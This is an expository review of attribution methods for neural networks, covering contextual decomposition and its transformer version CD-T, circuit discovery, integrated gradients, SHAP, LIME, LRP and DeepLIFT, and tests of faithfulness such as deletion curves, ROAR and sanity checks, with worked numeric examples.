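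Singh and colleagues also applied ACD to digits that adversarial attacks had altered slightly to change the network's answer. For each of five types of attack, they compared the order in which pixels joined the hierarchy before and after the attack. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76 for ACD, and between 0.13 and 0.26 when they built the hierarchy from occlusion scores instead. Singh and colleagues take this stability as evidence that ACD captures fundamental features of the image. But the attacks changed the network's answer, and a faithful explanation should reflect that change somewhere.

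### Dividing up attention

A transformer's attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query and another's key gives an attention score. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. A decomposition therefore has to handle the product of queries and keys, the softmax, and the product of weights and values.

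*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Wong and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to apply contextual decomposition to attention, using a language model that adds a single attention head to an LSTM. Its softmax rule follows the image rule for ReLU. The chosen features get softmax(β), and the remainder gets the actual attention weights minus softmax(β). The paper uses a similar rule for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector using its mean and spread.

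The test of this result was whether the subject of a sentence got a higher attribution for the matching verb form than for the wrong one. For simple English sentences with a plural subject, such as "The boys greet", the attention model preferred the correct verb in 99.3 per cent of cases, but the subject's attribution was higher for the correct verb in only 11.7 per cent. Across all the English plural constructions, the attribution figure was between 2 and 16 per cent, while for singular subjects it was at least 89 per cent. The Dutch attention model had the same problem, but less severely. An LSTM without attention did better in most plural constructions.

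Jumelet and colleagues explained a similar pattern in an LSTM by a default preference for singular verbs. Kersten and colleagues saw no such bias in their models' accuracy and left the cause open. Either the attention model gets the plural from something other than the subject, or the decomposition rules assign the subject's contribution to the wrong part, and their test can't distinguish between the two.

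*Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, July 2024) introduced the first version of contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T). This version avoids decomposing the softmax by dividing only the values and multiplying both parts by the real attention weights. Hsu and colleagues found this easier to implement and said it gave reliable results. For ReLUs, they used the averaged rule.

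For the version they presented at the 2025 ICLR conference, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, divided the attention weights too. Queries, keys and values each follow the rule for linear layers, with the bias shared in proportion. The relevant part then passes through the head as follows:

relevant scores = β of the key × β of the query / √d

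relevant weights = softmax(relevant scores)

relevant output = relevant weights × β of the values

Here d is the length of the key vectors. At each step, γ is whatever remains of the real quantity.

The July 2024 and ICLR versions can divide an attention head's output differently. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B, with attention scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 0, so the head outputs 0.88. The chosen feature is token A, which supplies its own key and value but has no influence on the query. The July 2024 version attributes the whole 0.88 to A. In the ICLR version, the β of the query is zero, so both relevant scores are zero. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.5 each, so A gets 0.5 and the remaining 0.38 goes to γ. Removing A's value would lower the output by the full 0.88.

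Both versions also give a feature no credit at a head if it affects that head's output only by redirecting attention, even when the effect is large. Suppose the feature changes only the query, raising A's attention score from 0 to 2, while A's value comes from elsewhere. The head outputs 0.88 with the feature and would output 0.5 without it. Both versions still give the feature a score of 0 for this head, because the relevant output is always a multiple of the β of the values, which is 0 here.

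### From scores to circuits

CD-T can measure how much any component of a transformer contributes to any later one, whereas CD in an LSTM had always started from words. To score an attention head, Hsu and colleagues set β to the head's activation minus its average over a reference set of inputs, and γ to that average. They then carry both parts forward to the target, which can be the logits or another head.

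They use these scores to find circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a particular task. The search works backwards from the output. It scores every head by its contribution to the task's result and selects the highest-scoring ones, which become the targets for the next round. When the target is another head, the score is the total absolute size of its β divided by that of its γ. After each round, the algorithm drops any head from the circuit whose removal improves performance on the task. It stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or when another round brings no improvement.

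The July 2024 version had no pruning step and kept six heads per round. Hsu and colleagues applied it to a BERT model that predicts prostate cancer grades from pathology reports. CD-T's circuit had 30 heads and recovered 46.0 per cent of the full model's output for the correct grade. Path patching, an older method that swaps activations and reruns the model, recovered 41.9 per cent with only 18 heads, so the comparison is not quite even. Random circuits recovered about 1 per cent. CD-T took just under two hours per round, and path patching took a little over three and a half.

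In a survey like the one for ACD, eleven graduate students were better at picking the more accurate of two BERT models when they used CD-T than when they used the popular methods LIME and SHAP. Integrated gradients did about as well as CD-T on film reviews and better on news articles.

The ICLR version used three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with the right name. In the greater-than task, the same model must complete a date range with an end year later than the start year. In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

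Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T's rankings with the manually identified circuits using ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the known circuit ranks above one from outside it. CD-T averaged 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and ran in seconds. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and tests the model after each removal, often took hours and was no more accurate on any of the tasks. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of such changes from gradients, was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks. CD-T was especially good at finding backup heads and heads that make the correct answer less likely.

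The handmade circuits are an imperfect standard, so the researchers also compared CD-T's circuits with random ones. They defined faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves, with 0 for a model whose heads are all ablated and 1 for the full model. Their abstract describes the CD-T circuits as "80% more faithful" than random circuits, which is easy to misread. The test behind this phrase asks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 80 per cent of random circuits of a given size. CD-T's circuits passed against random circuits with up to about 60 per cent of the model's nodes on the two GPT-2 tasks, and up to 80 per cent on the docstring task. They themselves contained only 0.4 per cent of the nodes for indirect objects and 5.5 per cent for greater-than, but 31.3 per cent for docstrings. (For indirect objects, a node was a head at one position in the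 sentence.)

As the researchers added heads in order of importance, CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on every task. Handmade circuits of the same size were more faithful than those from either method. A circuit can perform well on average and still give many wrong answers. On docstrings that the full model completed correctly, CD-T's circuit had an average logit difference of 3.235, compared with the model's 3.661, but it chose the right variable only 57 per cent of the time, and the original handmade circuit did so 54 per cent of the time.

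### The hand-chosen parts

Hsu and colleagues describe CD-T as using "mathematical decomposition equations with no approximations". This is true in that β and γ add up to the real activations and the method doesn't extrapolate from a gradient. But how to divide the activations between β and γ is still a choice. For example, the attention rule changed between the two versions.

The ICLR version also relies on several manual adjustments. Scores tend to differ in size between layers, so the researchers divide each score by its layer's average. They also set by hand how many heads to select in each round. When β and γ have opposite signs, which can cause numerical instability, the algorithm may set one of them to zero and the other to their sum. If this were applied after the ReLU in the earlier example, where the parts were 2 and −2, it would set both to zero and erase the credit that the ReLU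 rule had just assigned.

The reference averages also need some preparation, although according to the abstract the method needs no handmade examples. The averages for indirect objects come from sentences in which random names replace the original ones, and the docstring averages come from functions with random variable names. Someone had to choose what to randomise, and that choice determines which part of an activation counts as relevant.

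### Tests on other models and tasks

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared six circuit-finding methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, using their own implementation of CD-T. They measured how much of its performance the model kept when the components outside the circuit took their values from a corrupted sentence, and again when those components were set to zero. They also counted how many of 15 well-known heads each method ranked among its top components.

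| Method | Score with corrupted values outside | Score with zeros outside | Known heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 of 15 | 25 |
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 of 15 | 66 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 of 15 | 3,322 |

CD-T was the fastest method, and its circuit preserved most or all of the model's performance. But it found none of the known heads, which seems hard to reconcile with an average ROC AUC of 97 per cent. The results differ partly because Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads and left every feed-forward block in place, while Seth and colleagues ranked both kinds of component together. All twelve of the model's feed-forward blocks were in CD-T's top fifteen, which left room for only three heads. None of the three was a known head, so competition from the feed-forward blocks can't explain the whole discrepancy. ACDC scored poorly partly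 because the test forced its circuit to a fixed size.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) adapts CD-T to ordinary text, where a sentence often has no obvious corrupted version. It takes the reference averages from real examples, with equal numbers from each class. It also replaces the score for internal targets, which measures the size of a contribution but ignores its direction, so a head that pushes strongly towards the wrong answer can rank as high as one that pushes towards the right answer. The new score measures how far a head's β points towards the correct label and away from the others, so heads that push against the correct label get negative scores.

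They tested these changes on sentiment classification in Indonesian with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 512 attention heads. The circuits had about 63 heads on average. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reduced accuracy by 52.8 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent for the same number of random heads from outside the circuit and 3.9 per cent for heads with negative scores. Keeping only the circuit's heads preserved 81 per cent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 43 per cent for the random heads. Results were similar in the larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where accuracy fell by 53.9 per cent for the circuit and 4.3 per cent for random heads.

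The circuits also carried over to related languages, though less strongly. In Buginese, ablating the 1B model's circuit reduced accuracy by 17.4 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent when random heads were ablated. Keeping only the random heads preserved 88 per cent of the model's accuracy in Buginese, so preserved accuracy alone would have been poor evidence that a method had found the right heads.

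## How do other attribution methods assign importance?

Contextual decomposition follows chosen features forward through a network. Its main alternatives use gradients, remove features and rerun the model, or pass the output's score backwards. They often give different scores for the same prediction, even when every calculation is correct. A function of two inputs is enough to show why:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

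At the input (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 1, so f = 1. The sum is −2 at the baseline (0, 0), −1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), so f = 0 at all three. Neither input has any effect by itself, and the whole output comes from their combination. An attribution gives one number per input, so each method has to divide this interaction between the two inputs.

### Gradients

The plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. It takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no baseline. At (1, 1) the ReLU is active, so the gradient is (1, 2). For images, researchers often plot the gradient's absolute value as a saliency map, which hides whether a pixel supports a class or counts against it.

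Gradient × input applies the activation × gradient estimate to the network's inputs:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The amount of computation is the same, and the implied baseline is zero. In the example, the scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 2 = 2. Removing x₂ lowers the output by only 1. The second score overestimates this effect because the calculation extends the ReLU's slope past the point where the function becomes flat.

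The scores add up to 3, but the output is 1 because of the bias of −2. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, FullGrad, that adds the bias contributions to recover the full output. Biases also make gradient × input scores jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. An input of 9.99 gets a score of 0, and an input of 10.01 gets a score of 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01.

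### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

Integrated gradients measures how much each input contributes as all the inputs move together from the baseline to their actual values. In the example, the line passes through the points (α, α), where the sum inside the ReLU is 3α − 2, so the ReLU is off for the first two thirds of the line and the gradient is (1, 2) for the last third. Averaged over the whole line, the gradient is 1/3 for the first input and 2/3 for the second, and these are also their scores.

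A computer approximates the continuous average with a finite number of steps, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of its correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In the example, ten equally spaced steps ending at the input give (0.4, 0.8), which adds up to 1.2, and a hundred give (0.34, 0.68), which adds up to 1.02. The correct total is known in advance, so anyone can check whether they used enough steps.

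The averaging matters most when the network's response flattens out. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog reports that in the fireboat photograph, gradients at low brightness picked out the boat and its spout of water, while gradients at full brightness explained almost nothing. The low-brightness gradients were also much larger, so they dominated the average.

Choosing a baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for pictures and an all-zero vector for words, while Sarpong and Commey consider zero almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. One problem with a black baseline is that a black pixel has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0, so it scores zero even if the network recognises an object by its black outline.

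### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion scores each feature by ablating it, which takes one forward pass per feature, plus one for the original input. In the example, removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to f(0, 1) = 0, and removing x₂ lowers it to f(1, 0) = 0, so both inputs score 1.

For images, researchers usually cover a patch instead of a single pixel. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores concentrated on the main subject of a photograph only when the patches were large.

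Shapley values, which the original contextual decomposition uses to divide up each tanh, can also be calculated for a network as a whole:

score of xᵢ = average over orders of [output with xᵢ and the features before it − output with only the features before it]

If x₁ is added first in the example, the output stays at 0, and adding x₂ then raises it to 1. If x₂ is added first, x₁ gets the whole increase. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 1/2. Occlusion measures only the effect of adding an input last, when all the others are already present.

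Integrated gradients also follows a path from the baseline to the input, but it takes a straight line, while adding features one at a time follows the edges of a box. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller input at every point on the line. Shapley values give each input 1/2 because the output stays at zero until both are present. The researchers say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

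The main disadvantage of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. An exact calculation runs the model once for every subset of features, which is 2ᵈ times for d features, or just over a million times for 20. In practice, researchers estimate the values by sampling feature orders or subsets.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP applies Shapley values to a model's expected prediction when only some features are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores plus the expected prediction with no features known must equal the prediction. A missing feature must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, that feature's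 score must not fall.

The theorem doesn't specify what the model's output should be when a feature is missing. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, both features are 0 in half the examples and 1 in the other half. The average prediction is 1/2, and the prediction at (1, 1) is 1. Estimating a missing feature from the known ones gives both features a score of 1/4, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Drawing missing features at random from the data instead gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0.

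Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way, but their standard approximation assumes that features are independent, which results in the second. Researchers still disagree about which is better, according to Sarpong and Commey. The first can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses, while the second runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. The second seems the better guide for someone who wants to change the output in this example, since changing x₂ has no effect on it.

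LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. It runs the network on many copies of the input with random features removed, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Each φᵢ is a feature's score. The fit often includes a penalty that limits the number of features used. The researcher chooses the number of runs and what replaces a missing feature. For images, LIME typically replaces a patch with the average of its neighbours.

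The example has only four possible copies. If they all have equal weight, the best fit gives each input 1/2. If the weight halves with every input removed, each input gets 2/3, and the total rises to 4/3. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values exactly, which LIME's usual weights don't guarantee. Their method, Kernel SHAP, forces the linear model to match the network when all features are present and when none are. Among the other copies, it gives the highest weights to those with nearly all or nearly none of their features.

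### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output's score and passes it back one layer at a time. A unit with relevance R divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to the unit's weighted sum:

relevance of input i = R × wᵢxᵢ / (sum of all the wx terms)

The ε-rule, a widely used version of LRP, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass and has an implied baseline of zero.

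In the example, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2, so the formula divides the output of 1 into 1/3 and 2/3. Ancona and colleagues instead include the bias in the denominator, which makes it 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and changes the scores to 1 and 2. They prove that, ignoring the small ε, this version equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, where it holds for both versions of the formula.

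DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, explains differences from a chosen reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and then makes one backward pass. For each nonlinear unit, its basic Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a ratio:

multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the ReLU's input rises from −2 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 1/3, and multiplying it by the weights gives (1/3, 2/3). DeepLIFT often approximates integrated gradients in this way, with much less computation. For DNA sequences, the researchers used the background frequencies of the four letters as the reference, or averaged the scores over several references made by shuffling the sequence.

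LRP and DeepLIFT both work poorly with some common network components. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so LRP's ratio of output to input is about 50, although the slope there is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the ε-rule failed to give meaningful scores in networks with such functions, and that DeepLIFT failed in recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, had presented the method's handling of gated memory units as one of its strengths.

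### Why the answers differ

Contextual decomposition with the image-network rules is the last method applied to the example. These rules divide the bias in proportion to the size of each contribution. For x₁, the relevant part is 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 1/3. For x₂, it is 2 − 2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. In the table, d is the number of features.

| Method | What the score measures | Model runs | Baseline | Scores | Total |
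|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Slope at the input, extended to zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | Zero, implied | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope as all inputs rise together | 20–300 forward and backward | Chosen | 1/3, 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the input | 2ᵈ forward, if exact | Chosen | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Effect of removing the input alone | d + 1 forward | Chosen | 1, 1 | 2 |
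| Contextual decomposition | Part of the activation assigned to the input | 1 decomposed forward pass per feature | Zero, implied | 1/3, 2/3 | 1 |

Occlusion counts the whole interaction twice, because removing either input eliminates the output. Shapley values divide it equally, because both inputs are equally necessary. Integrated gradients and contextual decomposition divide it according to the weighted inputs, 1 and 2. Gradient × input uses only the slope at (1, 1), so it doesn't account for the function becoming flat nearby.

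Integrated gradients and contextual decomposition agree here only because both contributions are positive. For ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), where the output is also 1, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂, while contextual decomposition assigns them 2.25 and 0.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, report the interaction as a separate term instead of dividing it among the features. They contrast this with SHAP, which combines a feature's own effect and its share of the interactions in a single number.

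The methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, follow the same path from it and treat missing features the same way. Otherwise, the disagreement may only reflect differences in those choices.

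### Completeness, linearity and the network's internal design

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, apart from numerical or sampling error. The backward rules of DeepLIFT and LRP also satisfy it, except where gates or biases interfere. The plain gradient, occlusion and LIME generally don't satisfy it. Gradient × input satisfies it in linear models without a constant term and in ReLU networks without biases. In contextual decomposition, the scores of different features need not add up to the output.

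Linearity means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Sarpong and Commey list it as a property of every method discussed here except contextual decomposition, which their comparison doesn't cover. LIME doesn't satisfy it when the penalty determines which features to keep. Linearity is convenient for logit differences because the attribution for the "wonderful" logit minus the "awful" logit is the difference between the two logits' attributions.

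Sundararajan and colleagues add a third requirement, implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input should get the same attributions. They test it on two such networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. These networks are a counterexample to one of Sarpong and Commey's comparisons, which credits the Rescale rule with implementation invariance. SHAP has this property because it depends only on inputs and outputs, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. Contextual decomposition lacks it, giving x₁ a score of 2.25 in the first network and 2 in the second.

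If the aim is to explain how an input affects an output, it seems wrong for two equivalent networks to get different attributions. But someone who plans to edit a network's internal activations needs to know which of the two they have.

### Saturation and conflicting features

A feature can also score zero when it matters. One cause is saturation, where the output has already reached its limit. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network equivalent to

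y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and either input is enough to keep it there. The gradient is zero, and occlusion also gives (0, 0) because removing one input doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all give (1/2, 1/2), because each is based on the change from the baseline, where the output was 0. Shapley values gave the same scores in the main example, even though removing one input there eliminated the entire output.

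Another cause is conflict between features. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is chest pain and x₂ is pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both symptoms are present, the sum is −0.1, so the output is 0. The gradient is zero at the input and along the straight line from the baseline, so gradient × input and integrated gradients both give (0, 0), even though removing x₂ would raise the output to 0.9.

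Shapley values do reveal this conflict, with scores of 0.45 and −0.45, and occlusion gives 0 and −0.9. DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that this rule averages the effect of the positive contributions before and after the negative ones are added. In the heart-attack unit, it produces the same scores as Shapley values. For the minimum of two inputs, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading, while RevealCancel divides it equally.

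These methods miss other conflicts too. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, uses a network that returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The output is the same at (0, 0) and (1, 1). LRP, integrated gradients and both DeepLIFT rules give each input a score of zero. Each input's Shapley value is also zero, because whichever input is added first lowers the output by 1 and the other raises it by 1, so each input's effects average to zero. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1, since changing either one alone lowers the output to 0.

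CAFE, the method developed by Dejl and colleagues, keeps positive and negative influences separate. On this network it can report +1 and −1 for each input, and a separate +1 for the bias. The user has to set how much of the cancelled influence appears in the scores. In experiments on tabular data, Dejl and colleagues found that an average of 49 per cent of the neurons in simple feed-forward networks had conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. This is a share of neurons, so it doesn't mean that half of the final attributions are wrong.

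The opposite error, overstating an input's effect, is also possible. Dejl and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a small network with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The two inputs received scores of −5.66 and 5.77, although the output changed by only about 0.11. They calculate that the second input, which acts negatively in this network, could have raised the output by at most 0.16.

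### Transformers and large language models

Attention multiplies its weights by the values, and the basic LRP formula doesn't cover such products. For example, when a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2, gradient × input gives each factor a score of 2, for a total of 4. A rule whose scores must add up to the result has to either split the 2 between the factors or treat the weight as fixed and give the whole 2 to the value, as the first version of CD-T did.

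Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search ran mainly to the end of 2024, name two standard methods for transformers. Transformer relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, passes a class score back through attention and feed-forward blocks and preserves the total at each layer. Attention rollout needs only a forward pass. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the information a token keeps, and multiplies the results across layers. This calculation doesn't use the output's score, so rollout gives the same map for every possible answer. Attention weights alone are also an incomplete guide, because different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

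For large language models, the survey treats attribution as largely an open problem and doesn't recommend a method. It is unclear what to score, since the features could be tokens, sentences, retrieved documents or worked examples in the prompt, and the output could be one token or a whole answer. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Occluding each token of a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 extra runs, although the same runs can be used to explain every token of a fixed answer. To explain a single output token, integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward and backward passes, while gradient × input takes one.

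The time these methods take helps explain the appeal of faster ones, such as edge attribution patching and CD-T, in recent work on language models. Researchers still use the slower methods when the number of features or the model is small enough. In 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed evaluated SHAP on GPT-2 Small, and Caicedo and colleagues used SHAP and integrated gradients as comparison methods for networks that process tables and images.

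## How is the faithfulness of an attribution measured?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes and plausible if it looks right to people. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. For example, Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested Guided Grad-CAM, which draws sharp maps of objects in photographs. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 91 per cent of images. But its scores had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of removing pixels, and the map changed little when they used it to explain a different class. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, make the same distinction for tumour classifiers. A map that overlaps more with the tumour locates it better, but this doesn't establish that the classifier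 relies more on the tumour.

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a network trained on real data, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. Most change the input and compare the result with what the attribution predicts. Others change the network, or use an artificial task with a known answer.

### Removing features in order

A deletion test replaces features with a baseline value one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, until none of the original features remain. The deletion curve plots the model's output after each replacement. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

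Suppose a linear model multiplies four features by fixed weights and adds the results, for an output of 20.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

Gradient × input ranks the features A, B, C, D. The plain gradient is just the weight, so it ranks them D, C, B, A. With zero as the replacement value, the two rankings give these outputs:

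| Test | Ranking | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A, B, C, D | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Deletion | D, C, B, A | 18 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Insertion | A, B, C, D | 9 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 15.5 |
| Insertion | D, C, B, A | 2 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 9.5 |

The mean of the four outputs serves as the area under the curve. Gradient × input wins both tests.

Researchers who work with text often use two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top few features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. A good attribution has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. For the top two features in the example, gradient × input scores 15 on comprehensiveness and 5 on sufficiency, while the plain gradient scores 5 and 15.

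Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree when features are redundant. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing the top-ranked word doesn't change the prediction, so comprehensiveness is zero, the worst result. Keeping only that word doesn't change the prediction either, so sufficiency is also zero, the best result.

All these tests use only the order of the scores. To test their sizes as well, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describe a common measure that takes many sets of features, all of the same size, and calculates

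correlation between (sum of the attributions in a set) and (drop in output when that set goes to baseline)

Across the six pairs formed by the four features, gradient × input has a correlation of 1 with the actual drops, and the plain gradient has a correlation of −0.98. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every gradient × input attribution would still give 1, but the predicted drops would be twice as large as the actual ones. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey also cover, accounts for scale by averaging the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes.

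### Retraining after removal

A photograph with thousands of pixels missing is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may drop because the image is unfamiliar and not because information was lost. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information was still there.

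Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, where a larger drop means a better attribution.

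The training was repeated five times for each combination of method and removal level, and the results were compared with those from two pixel rankings that ignore the network, one random and one produced by a simple edge detector.

The retraining method was validated on synthetic data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which wrongly made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

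On three large image datasets, the standard methods all did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every removal level: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a backward pass that discards negative gradients at each ReLU). Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance.

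Later work has weakened this conclusion. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a dataset of birds in two ways, neither of which used the network. After retraining, accuracy was 71 per cent with scattered random pixels missing but only 28 per cent with a single random rectangle missing. ROAR therefore gives better scores to attributions that remove solid blocks. This bias may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed.

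Song and colleagues blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD is a later variant of ROAR meant to reduce such distortions.

They also construct a case where a useless map gets a better ROAR score. Suppose the label is the first of two coin flips, and an attribution points to either the first or the second flip depending on the model. A map that always points to the first flip contains no information about the model, but it scores better because deleting the flip it points to always removes the label.

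ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one that produced the attributions. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, the retrained network can use the other after the first is removed. Accuracy then stays high even though the attribution was right.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network rather than the images. In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes in these checks, it can't explain what the network has learned.

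Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The maps also remained correlated with the originals if the signs of the scores were ignored, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so features of the image remain visible in the maps even when the gradients are meaningless.

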